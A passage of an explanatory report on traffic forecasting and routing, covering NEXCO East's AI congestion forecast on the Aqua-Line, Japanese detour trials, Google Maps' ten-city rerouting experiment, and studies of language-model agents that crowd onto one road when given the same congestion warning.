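Drivers' reactions can also make the forecast wrong. If it predicts a clear road at 20:00 and too many people wait until then, they will cause an unexpected jam. A forecast that no one read would keep its excellent test scores, so a worsening record could mean that the model is deteriorating or that more drivers are acting on its forecasts.

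NEXCO East could partly separate the two explanations, because the model uses the crowd at noon and drivers see the forecast only afterwards. The company could train a copy of the model only on days before December 2017, then give it the noon figures for later days to estimate what traffic would have been if nobody had read a forecast. If actual traffic was regularly lower than this estimate at the predicted peak and higher later in the evening, drivers had probably delayed their trips. The estimate would become less reliable as new shops opened and travel habits changed. Publishing the forecast only on alternate days would give cleaner evidence.

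### What drivers say they did

At the launch, NEXCO East promised to check whether drivers changed their behaviour and whether congestion eased. In its later announcements, the evidence on behaviour comes from surveys, not traffic counts.

The largest survey, in 2018, drew 12,538 answers, and 90.1 per cent of respondents wanted to use the forecast in future. That figure measures the forecast's popularity, but a driver can be glad to know about a jam and still drive into it. The companies recruited respondents through the operator's website and mailing list, among other channels, so people already interested in traffic information were probably overrepresented.

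NEXCO East's *"AI Congestion Prediction" Trial to Start on the Keiyo Road on 28 July 2022* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of 315 frequent Aqua-Line users who had consulted the forecast. Of these, 57.1 per cent had changed their travel time or route, and 18.4 per cent had driven at the busy time as planned. When NEXCO East presented the same survey again in 2025, the figures were 75.6 and 24.4 per cent. The 2025 figures seem to leave out the quarter of respondents who gave neither answer, since 57.1 is 75.6 per cent of 75.5, the sum of the two original figures. The 57.1 per cent figure is the better estimate of how many users changed their plans.

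Even so, the forecast's effect on traffic depends on the share of drivers who read it, which the companies have not reported. If one driver in 50 reads it and 57 per cent of those readers change their plans, about 25 of 2,200 cars leave the peak hour. If one driver in five reads it, about 250 leave. On a road that jams at 2,100 vehicles an hour, removing 25 cars would usually make no difference, but removing 250 could prevent the jam.

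In 2021 the IEEE BigData conference accepted a paper on the system, *Traffic Dispersion by Predicting Traffic Conditions based on Population Distribution*. *AI Congestion Prediction: Accurate Forecasts of Traffic up to Half a Day Ahead*, a set of slides from the Japanese mobile-industry consortium MCPC, mentions the paper and claims a strong effect on behaviour. Its evidence is the 2019 survey and a similar survey from the Kan-Etsu Expressway, in which 81.6 per cent of respondents reported a change.

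### Trials in Ise, Kyoto and on the Chuo Expressway

Other Japanese trials did measure traffic, though on a small scale. One took place in spring 2021 in Ise, where a level crossing holds up traffic. *On a Trial of Detour Guidance Using an AI Congestion Forecasting Model in the Ise Area*, by Fujii, Masuda and a colleague, describes a model that forecast the wait at the crossing ten minutes ahead. When the model predicted a jam and the detour around the crossing was clear, roadside signs directed drivers to the detour.

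At weekends, about 24 fewer vehicles an hour used the crossing. On weekdays, the 90th-percentile travel time fell by about 14 seconds. The weekend figure compares three days in March with three in April and May, so it could easily be due to chance or the season. In a check on six days, the crossing was congested 17 per cent of the time, and for about two-thirds of that time the signs were still directing drivers towards it.

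In November 2022, the transport ministry (MLIT) put up a sign in Kyoto to divert drivers from a crowded street near the main temples. When the forecast travel time reached 20 minutes, the sign advised drivers bound for Osaka to turn right. MLIT's *Verifying the Effects of the Trial* compares one Saturday with a Saturday the year before and finds hardly any change in the share of drivers turning right. MLIT considers a major reason to be that Google Maps was sending drivers straight on at the time. The publisher of a forecast may therefore need to know what drivers' other sources recommend to predict how drivers will react to it.

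Lead time also matters. MLIT's *AI Congestion Forecasting Using ETC2.0 Probe Data* (2026), on later work in Kyoto, concludes that five minutes' notice is too short for people to change their means of transport. The researchers now forecast a week ahead instead.

Since November 2022, a website has offered congestion forecasts for the next four hours on the Chuo Expressway west of Tokyo. MLIT's *Congestion Forecasting by AI (Trial)* reports about 100 visits a day in the first year. So few readers could hardly affect traffic on an expressway. About 60 per cent of those who answered a poll on the site said they would change their travel time. In a survey on a tourism app with the same forecasts, about 30 per cent of 134 respondents said they had put off their journey home.

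### The tolls of July 2023

Since 22 July 2023, Aqua-Line drivers have also had a financial reason to avoid the peak. On weekends and holidays, the toll towards Kawasaki for an ordinary car with an electronic toll card rose from 800 to 1,200 yen for trips between 13:00 and 20:00, and fell to 600 yen for trips between 20:00 and midnight.

Chiba Prefecture compared the year before the new tolls with the year after. Total traffic on the days studied rose by 3 per cent, but the delay at the worst time of day fell by about 16 per cent, from 45 minutes to 38 on Sundays. On Saturdays, 2 per cent fewer vehicles crossed in the higher-toll hours and 10 per cent more crossed after 20:00. By spring 2024, however, peak crossing times on both Saturdays and Sundays were longer than in the spring before the new tolls.

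The forecast was public in both years, so comparing them cannot show its effect. Comparing the years before and after the forecast began in 2017 would not isolate its effect either, because the coupons started at the same time, the pandemic followed, and average daily traffic grew from 46,800 vehicles in fiscal 2017 to 51,800 in fiscal 2022.

In Chiba's survey, drivers who had thoroughly looked up tolls or traffic information were more likely to know about the new tolls and to have changed their plans. The forecast may have helped them choose a better time, but people who plan carefully are more likely both to look things up and to avoid jams.

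The prefecture planned a larger difference between peak and off-peak tolls from April 2025. In March 2026, NEXCO East's *[CA] Social experiment on time-based ETC tolls on Tokyo Wan Aqua-Line Expressway* (2026) reported that congestion had eased somewhat and that the tolls would continue for another fiscal year. The announcement does not isolate the forecast's contribution to the easing.

### Telling drivers which route is faster

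Drivers going from Kisarazu towards Tokyo can also go round the bay, by the Tateyama Expressway and the Keiyo Road. NEXCO East and Docomo began a trial of a service that compares the two routes on 19 November 2025. According to NEXCO East's *New service "AI Route Judge ~Aqua vs Keiyo/Tateyama~" Demonstration experiment begins* (2025), users choose one of three destinations and a time that afternoon, and see how long each route should take and which is faster. The forecast uses the travel time expected on each stretch of road when the car gets there, so it avoids the delay that makes live travel times misleading.

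One of the service's aims is to ease congestion by spreading traffic between the routes, which works only if drivers react to the forecast. According to the announcement, the comparison uses Docomo's forecasting technology, NEXCO East's engineering knowledge and traffic statistics from the Metropolitan Expressway. The announcement does not describe any step that accounts for drivers who change route after reading the result.

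Accounts of the daily forecast don't describe such a step either. In MCPC's *AI Congestion Prediction*, Terada explains that one model estimates from the crowd how many vehicles will want to use the road, and a second turns that number into a travel time. A model trained on recent days may partly reflect how drivers usually react to the forecast, because some drivers on those days had read it. But that forecast covered a single road, and drivers may react differently to a direct comparison of two routes.

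Ignoring drivers' reactions is riskier when a forecast compares routes than when it compares departure times. Drivers who avoid 17:00 can spread over several other hours, while those who avoid the slower of two routes all end up on the other one, as in the simulations where traffic swung between two roads. The daily forecast comes out once, at 13:00. If the route comparison is also not updated after that, there is no way to correct it when too many drivers follow it.

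Too few drivers may switch for this to matter. In Chiba's survey, only 3 per cent of the drivers who knew the details of the new tolls had taken another route because of them, while 39 per cent had changed their travel time. NEXCO East planned to consider a permanent service after checking the trial's effects and hearing from customers, but it does not appear to have published results by early December 2026.

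## Rerouting drivers in ten American cities

A forecast can stay accurate after drivers react to it and still leave them with longer trips than necessary. Suppose 1,000 drivers travel from one town to another every morning. The coast road is wide and always takes 60 minutes. The valley road is narrow and takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers on it, so it takes 30 minutes if half of them use it.

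| Drivers in the valley | Minutes by the valley road | Minutes by the coast road | Average minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 750 | 45 | 60 | 48.75 |
| 500 | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| 250 | 15 | 60 | 48.75 |

As long as anyone uses the coast road, the valley road is faster, so drivers keep switching until all 1,000 take the valley road and everyone's trip lasts 60 minutes. This is the user equilibrium. A traffic service that forecasts 60 minutes for both roads will be exactly right. The system optimum is an even split, with an average trip of 45 minutes, but the service can't bring it about by forecasting it. If it announced 30 minutes for the valley road, drivers on the coast road would switch and make the forecast wrong.

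The equilibrium is slow because drivers ignore the delay they cause to others. Each extra car adds 0.06 minutes to the trip of every driver in the valley. When 500 drivers are there, one who switches from the coast road saves 30 minutes and delays the others by a total of 30 minutes. When 900 are there, the next driver saves only 6 minutes and delays the others by a total of 54 minutes.

Game theorists call the ratio between the two averages, here 60 to 45, the price of anarchy. If travel times rise linearly with traffic, the ratio can't be higher than this, according to *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025). It can be higher on roads that clog more suddenly. If the valley road took 60 minutes times the fourth power of the share of drivers using it, the best division would average about 28 minutes, less than half the equilibrium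 time. In other cases the gap is tiny, as in the Bonn route-choice experiment.

A service would not need to direct every driver to save time. Sending 100 of the 1,000 by the coast road would cut the average journey from 60 minutes to 54.6, more than a third of the possible saving. Çolak, Lima and González reach a similar conclusion in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, using a model of centralised routing in which a moderate concern for the common good is enough to save a significant amount of time.

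### The experiment on Google Maps

Google Maps predicts traffic from sources including its users' live data and governments' historical records, according to *How Google Maps uses AI to forecast traffic* (Wang, 2026). It normally looks for the best route for each trip separately. In an experiment published in *Nature Cities* in 2026, Google changed this in ten American cities. *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route* (Roepel, 2026) lists Seattle, Salt Lake City, Chicago, Los Angeles and Atlanta among them.

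In the experiment described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026), the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments in each city. Over six months, they alternated between days with ordinary routing and days on which the app added a penalty to these segments when it compared routes. On those days, the app recommended a way round them if it could find one with a similar travel time on similar types of road.

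Suppose a driver can get to work in 30 minutes by a crowded highway or in 31 by another road. The app normally recommends the highway. If it adds two imaginary minutes to the highway, it recommends the other road instead. It still recommends the highway to a driver whose only alternative takes 40 minutes. The recommendation changed for under 2 per cent of the trips that Google observed.

### Why whole cities switched together

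The usual way to test a change in an app is to apply it to a random half of trips and compare them with the rest. On shared roads, this can give the wrong answer, because rerouting some drivers can also shorten the trips of the others. Suppose a highway trip takes 20 minutes, and the app sends a random half of the drivers by an alternative that takes 20.5. With less traffic on the highway, the remaining drivers need only 19 minutes. Comparing the two groups suggests that rerouting adds a minute and a half to a trip, but the average trip has fallen from 20 minutes to 19.75.

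*The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in simulations where drivers with and without navigation share the roads. Google avoided it by changing the routing for a whole city at once and comparing days, which is called a switchback design. Most jams clear overnight, so one day's routing should have little effect on the next day's traffic. Because a week has an odd number of days, alternating the routing daily puts Mondays under ordinary routing one week and altered routing the next. Rain and accidents balance out less predictably, which is one reason to run the experiment for months.

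But a switchback measures only quick reactions. Drivers who don't use the app had little chance to learn that a highway had become faster, because it was faster only every other day. If Google made the change permanent, some of them might move back to the highway, and people who had avoided driving at rush hour might start driving then. The long-run gain could therefore be smaller than the measured one.

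In any one city at any one hour, random variation can easily hide a change of 2 per cent, so the researchers used a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the effects for all cities and hours together on the assumption that they are related. This shifts each estimate towards the average, and shifts it further when the data are noisier.

Suppose the average effect is 2 per cent and the true effects in individual cities typically differ from it by one percentage point. The estimate from one city's own data is 5 per cent, with a typical error of three points. The weight on that estimate is the variance between cities divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, or 1/(1 + 9), which is one-tenth. The pooled estimate for the city is then 2.3 per cent. With a typical error of one point, the weight would be one-half and the pooled estimate 3.5 per cent. Pooling makes the estimates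 steadier, but if rerouting backfired in one city, it could also make the result there look better than it was.

### Small gains on many roads

On the targeted segments, speeds rose by about 2 per cent and fuel consumption rates fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent. On all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 per cent, and by 0.5 per cent in the morning and afternoon peaks. Arora and Kreidieh describe the estimates for this larger set of roads as more diffuse.

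A driver who spends 30 minutes on affected roads saves only about six seconds. But everyone on those roads benefits, including people who don't use Google Maps. Arora and Kreidieh estimate potential savings of thousands of tons of CO₂ equivalent per city per year, assuming that the effect would last and that faster roads would not attract many extra trips.

Rerouted drivers may have longer trips even when roads get faster. Suppose every trip in a city takes 20 minutes, all of it on affected roads. A speed gain of 0.35 per cent saves each driver about four seconds. If 2 per cent of drivers take a detour, the city as a whole loses time only if their trips become more than about three and a half minutes longer. The recommended alternatives had similar travel times, so total travel time probably fell.

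In Atlanta, the altered routing moved cars from the central highway to many other road segments, mostly around the edge of the area, and traffic on each rose slightly. This can raise average speeds because removing a few cars from a crowded road speeds it up more than adding them to a quiet road slows it down. Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, found a similar pattern in New York, where small reductions in traffic led to large gains in speed.

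Most of the experiment's authors work for Google, which has an interest in showing that its app is good for cities. Outside researchers could check the results against roadside sensors if they had the list of segments and the dates on which the routing changed. The team did include people who had studied the harm apps can do. One collaborator, Alexandre Bayen of the University of California, Berkeley, had discussed in a video research which found that an app can help an individual driver while making congestion worse overall. Planetizen's *Navigation Apps Might Hurt Traffic Congestion More Than Help* described the video in 2018.

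### What happens as more drivers use an app

The experiment changed the advice users received without changing how many people used the app. An earlier Google study simulated the benefit of having the app at all in Salt Lake City and, as Cornacchia and colleagues report, found average savings of 6.5 per cent in travel time and 1.7 per cent in CO₂ emissions. Because these savings are for the app's users and the traffic data came from the Covid-19 pandemic, the study doesn't show what would happen to everyone on a crowded network if many more drivers followed the app.

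Cornacchia and colleagues examined this in simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome. They raised the share of drivers following a navigation service from zero to 100 per cent in steps of ten points, using routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors to represent imperfect knowledge.

When everyone followed a service, the number of road segments with at least one car fell by 12 to 14 per cent in Florence, 4 to 7 per cent in Milan and 10 to 14 per cent in Rome, depending on the service. Traffic concentrated on highways and main roads.

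The effect on emissions in heavy traffic varied between cities. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut CO₂ emissions by 19 to 22 per cent when all drivers followed them. In Rome, emissions were lowest when 40 per cent of drivers used Google Maps, and at higher shares they eventually rose to 2.2 per cent above the level with no navigation. With Bing Maps, emissions were lowest at a 20 per cent share and rose to as much as 9.1 per cent above the level with no navigation. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the cities differed because the services sent Roman drivers onto major roads that were already busy, while Milan's major roads had room for more traffic.

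These simulations probably exaggerate the concentration. The researchers requested routes for future dates, so the services relied on typical traffic and did not respond as the simulated roads filled up. With live data, an app would send some drivers elsewhere. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a doctoral thesis by another member of the ten-city team, concludes that navigation apps have spread congestion across the network.

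Live data can cause other problems, though. *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (Toso, Frasca and Kibangou, 2023) models two routes with limited capacity, where some drivers follow an app and the rest have fixed habits. If many drivers use the app and follow it closely, more may head for the faster route than it can take. A queue then forms before the fork, even though the two routes together could carry all the traffic.

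More information can make trips slower even when it is perfectly accurate. Suppose two routes connect two towns, each with a wide stretch that always takes 60 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes 60 minutes times the share of all drivers on it. The northern route starts with its narrow stretch, and the southern route ends with its narrow stretch. Drivers split evenly, so every trip takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes. A little-known link, so short that it takes no time, runs from the end of the northern narrow stretch to the start of the southern one. Drivers who know about it can avoid both wide stretches. Then an app starts telling people about the link.

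| Drivers who know the link | Minutes for those who know | Minutes for the others | Average minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90 | 90 |
| 10% | 66 | 93 | 90.3 |
| 50% | 90 | 105 | 97.5 |
| All | 120 | – | 120 |

Drivers who know about the link are always faster than those who don't, so everyone has a reason to get the app. But once more than half of drivers have the app, even they are slower than they were before it existed. When everybody has it, each trip takes half an hour longer than at the start, and no driver can save time by ignoring the link.

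This is a version of Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road makes everyone's trip longer. In *Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi Kakhaki and colleagues, 2019), the road already exists and drivers differ in which roads they know. According to Toso and colleagues' summary, telling drivers about more routes can increase total travel time, and the loss can be greatest when everyone knows every route. The result depends on the shape of the network, and it does not show how common networks where this happens are in real cities.

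### Who chooses the route

An app can shift traffic even when its forecasts are accurate. If it correctly shows 30 minutes for one route and 31 for another, it still has to list one first, and many drivers will take that one. Machine-learning researchers call a platform's ability to steer people "performative power" and have proposed a formal measure of it.

Carissimo and colleagues cite a proof that recommendations cannot move fully rational drivers away from the user equilibrium when each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. In the coast and valley example, a rational driver advised to take the coast road knows that the valley is faster and ignores the advice. Carissimo and colleagues doubt that this describes real traffic, since people do follow apps. In the ten-city experiment, the alternative routes also took such similar times that drivers had little reason to check which was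 faster.

Roepel points out that drivers could still choose any other route on the screen. Arora and Kreidieh do not say whether Google told drivers or city governments about the experiment. Someone who follows the top recommendation probably assumes it is the fastest route. On days with altered routing, the top recommendation must sometimes have been slightly slower than another route by the app's own estimate.

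The same drivers may be sent on detours repeatedly. A commuter whose usual highway has a close substitute could get the detour every time the altered routing is on, while a neighbour with no good alternative never would. People who live beside the substitute road also get more traffic, and average speeds don't measure noise or danger to pedestrians. Google rerouted drivers only onto similar types of road, which gives residents of small streets some protection.

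In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly marked the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed and sent so many drivers down a single-track country road that residents of three villages could not get out (Loupia, 2026, *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*).

Governments can also change drivers' choices, but they usually have to do so openly. In January 2025, after decades of debate, New York City began charging most drivers $9 to enter its centre during the day. Cook and colleagues, a group that includes five members of the ten-city team, found that the toll raised speeds in the charging zone by 11 per cent. Speeds outside the zone also rose. The gain inside it was much larger than the 2 per cent on Google's targeted segments, but drivers had to pay the toll or stay away.

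A French decree of August 2022 required navigation apps to show each trip's environmental impact and to offer a motorway route at 20 km/h below the usual speed. France's highest administrative court annulled the decree a year later at the request of the navigation company Coyote (Pujol, 2026, *Vos trajets avec Waze et Google Maps sont-ils vraiment plus longs ?*).

An app could instead pay drivers to take the slower route, which would make the choice explicit. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) proposes a system that uses drivers' preferences and traffic data to decide what to offer each person. Its experiments show up to 11 per cent less congestion on highways and main roads. In the coast and valley example, if the 500 drivers with 30-minute trips each paid the value of 15 minutes to compensate the 500 on the coast road, everyone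 would be better off than at the equilibrium.

Without payments, competition limits how much an app can alter its routing. If the changes left a highway much faster than the alternatives, a rival could win users by sending them there. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that navigation services cannot reach the system optimum because they can't make drivers comply. Google's experiment suggests that a large service can still move traffic partway there when the detours are short. To reach the optimum in the coast and valley example, an app would have to give half its users trips twice as long as everyone else's, and many of them would soon look for another app.

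## A congestion warning given to AI agents and to people

In the route-choice experiments, traffic stayed fairly steady partly because people reacted differently to the same information. That variety could disappear if drivers let AI agents, programs in which a language model makes the decisions, choose their routes, since many agents may run on the same model. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents and people the same congestion messages in the same game.

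### Fifty agents on two roads

Every morning, 50 commuters choose between two identical roads. A trip on either road takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of commuters who choose it, so it takes 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road. An even split is both the user equilibrium and the system optimum.

The agents in the main experiment all ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, and each decision was a separate request. The prompt explained the game, listed the agent's own road and travel time on each of the last five days, and described the agent as relaxed, average or impatient about slow trips. It also told the agent to think about how other drivers might react to the same information. A computer assigned the roads at random on the first day, and the agents chose their roads on the next 59.

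Ezaki and colleagues compared four conditions, with ten runs of each. Each morning, agents received no traffic report, the previous day's travel times on both roads, a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before, or the same tip with a warning. The one-sentence warning was that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

| Morning report | Average trip, minutes | Agents changing road each day | Agents taking the road that was less crowded the day before |
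|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 7% | 4% |

The added sentence made the average trip about 30 minutes longer. In all ten runs with the warning, about 96 per cent of the agents settled on one road. Ezaki and colleagues continued these runs to day 100, and the agents were still crowded together at the end.

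Without any report, the agents switched back and forth between the roads, although they knew only their own past trips. In one run, all 29 agents with a slow trip changed roads the next day, while 19 of the 21 with a fast trip stayed. That put 48 agents on one road, and almost all the agents changed roads each morning from then on.

Ezaki and colleagues also simulated drivers who follow a simple learning rule, and these drivers reacted in the opposite way to the AI agents. Their trips averaged 61 minutes without a report and 91 minutes with yesterday's travel times, which made them swing back and forth. A traffic simulation built on such rules would therefore have poorly predicted how the AI agents react to information.

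### Why the empty road stayed empty

Suppose road B was almost empty yesterday. All 50 agents read that B is less crowded but that many drivers will switch to it. Nearly all of them believe this and stay on A, so B is almost empty again. The warning is a self-defeating forecast, because predicting a rush to B prevents the rush. B is still less crowded the next morning, so the agents receive the same message and react the same way.

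The agents' stated reasons fit this account. In the run that Ezaki and colleagues examined, 89 per cent of the reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. The model generates these reasons along with its choice, and they may not reflect how it chose.

The result is very far from a user equilibrium. With 47 agents on A and 3 on B, a trip on A takes 95.2 minutes. If one agent moved from A to B, its trip as the fourth car on B would take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, a saving of 69 minutes. Almost every agent could have made this saving on any morning.

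Agents kept taking A only partly because those that never tried B didn't find out how fast it was. When Ezaki and colleagues added yesterday's travel times to the warning, the average trip still took 86 minutes, and only 13 per cent of agents took the faster road. In groups of 20 without the travel times, the few agents that tried the empty road nearly always returned to the crowded one the next day.

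The wording also made some difference. With a stronger warning, nearly every agent took the same road, while one of two paraphrases of the original warning cut the average trip to 83 minutes. None of the messages gave a numerical forecast for the coming morning, so the experiment doesn't show whether a consistent forecast, such as 25 cars on each road, would have come true.

### Where the extra minutes come from

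If a share p of commuters takes one road on a given day, the average trip that day takes

p(20 + 80p) + (1 − p)(20 + 80(1 − p)) = 60 + 160(p − ½)²

To average this over many days, let f be the share of commuters who take the road that was less crowded the day before. On any day f is either p or 1 − p, so it is just as far from one half as p is. The average of a squared distance is the square of the average distance plus the variance, which gives

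average trip = 60 + 160 × ((average f − ½)² + variance of f)

In one run with the warning, f averaged 0.037 with a variance of 0.0007. The average trip therefore took 60 + 160 × (0.463² + 0.0007) ≈ 94.4 minutes. Nearly all of the extra 34 minutes came from the agents' constant bias against the named road. In one run with the bare tip, f averaged 0.504 with a variance of 0.0215. Bias added almost no time in that run, and day-to-day fluctuations added 3.4 minutes.

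The formula also explains why agents did about as badly with the warning as with no report. Without a report, 96 per cent of agents chose the emptier road, and with the warning only 4 per cent did. These shares are equally far from one half, although the crowd switched roads every day without a report and stayed on the same road with the warning.

If all 50 agents had chosen a road by coin toss, their trips would have averaged 60.8 minutes, less than the agents averaged with any of the four reports. As in the two-route simulation by Wahle and colleagues, random choice does well here because the roads are identical.

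### Changing the report and warning only some agents

In some runs, Ezaki and colleagues changed the report on day 31, replacing the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times. That day, between 96 and 100 per cent of agents took the road that had been almost empty, so the jam moved there and the average trip still took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings shrank over the following days, and trips averaged between 67 and 74 minutes from day 36 to day 50.

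When the tip and warning replaced travel times, no agent took the named road on the first day. So the agents' behaviour depended mostly on the latest message rather than on their history. But these changes swapped travel times for a tip as well as adding or removing the warning, so the effect isn't due to the warning alone.

Warning a minority worked better than warning everyone. In groups of 20, Ezaki and colleagues warned some agents and gave the rest yesterday's travel times. The average trip took 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with 5 agents warned, 69 with 10, 80 with 15 and 95 with all 20.

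A few warnings help because warned agents and agents given travel times tend to choose different roads. About 69.5 per cent of agents given travel times take the road that was less crowded the day before, compared with 3.8 per cent of warned agents. If a fraction w of agents receives the warning and each agent reacts as before, the share on that road is 0.695 − 0.657w, which equals one half when w is about 0.3. The warned agents then have the same role as the contrary responders in the Bonn experiment.

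This calculation gives roughly the right fraction of agents to warn but overstates the benefit. With 5 of 20 agents warned, it predicts an average trip of about 60 minutes, but the actual average was 65 because traffic still fluctuated. In groups of 50, the best result was about 64 minutes, with 12 agents warned. Giving all 50 the bare tip did almost as well, and a traffic service could do that without deciding whom to warn. To choose the right minority, the service would also have to know how agents react to each message, which depends on the model they run on.

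### Other models and reasoning

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the bare tip and the warning with Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google. They also tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, and switched on reasoning in both OpenAI models, so that each model worked through the problem before answering. These are the average trips in minutes over five runs:

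| Model | Tip | Tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 |

The warning added little time for Claude and Gemini because most of these agents already avoided the road named in the tip. About a quarter took it when given the tip alone, and about an eighth when the warning was added. This stronger avoidance lengthened the average trip by 11 to 12 minutes, but fluctuations also shrank, which offset much of the increase. Neither model produced a crowd as fixed as the one in the main experiment.

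Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini, though the warning still made trips longer in every pair of runs. GPT-6 Luna did much worse with reasoning, which is its default setting. Its agents crowded onto one road even when given the tip alone, without the warning, and 88 per cent of the stated reasons in one run mentioned other drivers switching or crowding. These agents seem to have considered the risk of crowding without being warned about it.

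More reasoning does not necessarily solve the problem. An agent may stay on A because it expects the others to switch to B. Or it may reason one step further, expect the others to stay on A for the same reason, and choose B. If every copy of the model stops at the same step, whichever step that is, they all take the same road.

### People in the same game

For comparison, Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 people online to play in 12 groups of 20 for 40 rounds. They paid each person a fixed sum plus a bonus of up to £2 for short trips. The six groups shown yesterday's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes per trip, and the six shown the tip and warning averaged 61.8. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

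The people averaged 62 minutes, about the same as a group of 20 would by tossing coins, but their choices were far from random. Of the 120 people who saw the warning, 9 took the named road at least 90 per cent of the time and 11 took it less than 10 per cent of the time. Most kept similar habits in both halves of the game. When asked afterwards what they usually did, 38 said they took the faster-looking road and 47 said they took the other one because they expected people to switch. Of 100 agents given the warning in groups of the same size, 98 took the named road less than 10 per cent of the time.

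The comparison between agents and people is not quite fair, because only the agents were told to consider how others might react. This may explain part of the gap between the two, but it can't explain why the warning changed the agents' behaviour, since they had the same instruction with every report. Ezaki and colleagues also ran the human groups after the main experiment with agents, and only the people played for money. With six groups per message, they could not rule out a small effect of the warning on people.

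### Mixed groups

Another 24 groups of 20 mixed people with 5, 10 or 15 GPT-5.4 mini agents, and every player received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many. The table shows average trip times in minutes and includes the all-human and all-agent groups for comparison.

| Agents in the group | People's trips | Agents' trips | All trips | People taking the named road |
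|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 | – | 61.8 | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |
| 20 | – | about 96 | about 96 | – |

People moved onto the road that the agents left nearly empty. With 15 agents in the group, 62 per cent of people took the named road in the first few rounds and 95 per cent did in the last ten. They didn't need to know how many agents there were. Their average guess of the agents' share was 63 per cent when the true share was 25 per cent, and only 69 per cent when it was 75 per cent.

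With up to 10 agents, the people could make up for almost all of the imbalance, but five people can't balance 15 agents. If all 15 agents take one road, their trips last 80 minutes and the people's trips last at least 40, so the average is at least 70, close to the observed 71. That average doesn't show that agents spent nearly twice as long on the road as people. If a real agent chose routes for a customer, the customer would have the longer trip.

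Every group with 15 agents was less balanced than every group with 5 or 10, but the formal evidence is weaker than this suggests. Ezaki and colleagues arranged the groups in eight sets of three, and imbalance rose with the number of agents in all eight. If the sets were independent, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. But the researchers recruited people for several sets at the same time, and if sets that shared a recruitment period count as one, the test has too few cases to reach the usual standard of significance. They also completed six of the groups after seeing earlier results.

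### Copies of one model

Ezaki and colleagues think the warning had such a large effect because copies of one model apply similar rules to a shared message. Describing some agents as relaxed and others as impatient did not create enough variety to prevent this. Their human participants did vary. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) also reports variety among people in a route-choice experiment, where some of the 15 players changed their habits considerably over 160 rounds. But copies of one model do not always crowd onto the same road. The same GPT-5.4 mini agents divided almost evenly when given the bare tip, because it left each of them about equally likely to take either road.

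Copies of a model have had trouble choosing differently in other experiments too. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of players to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them only if their answers differed. People gave the same answer 4 per cent of the time, while copies of the same model did so 27 per cent of the time on average, though the rate varied widely among the 16 models tested. The models often explained correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure answer. Agreement fell when Ballestero and colleagues paired different models, gave the models different personas, or told them to write a long list of answers and choose one at random. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference.

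In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of a model coordinated well in most two-player games, but several open-weight models did worse than the game-theoretic benchmark when their copies had to choose different actions.

*Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports a small experiment that varied how many of 11 agents shared a model. The agents repeatedly chose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side won a point while the others lost one. A single agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 0.11 points more per round than the other ten, which ran on a smaller Gemini model, though this could be chance. Six Pro agents earned 0.33 points less per round than the five on the smaller model. When all 11 ran on Pro, they each lost 0.40 points per round on average, whereas players choosing by coin toss would lose about 0.25.

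Chong and colleagues also gave every agent a private random number that it could use to choose. The Pro agents' choices became less alike in two of the three group sizes where this could be measured, but the agents didn't regain their advantage, and few of their choices followed the number. These results are tentative because each setting was run only one to three times, but they suggest that giving agents a random number may not be enough to make them use it.

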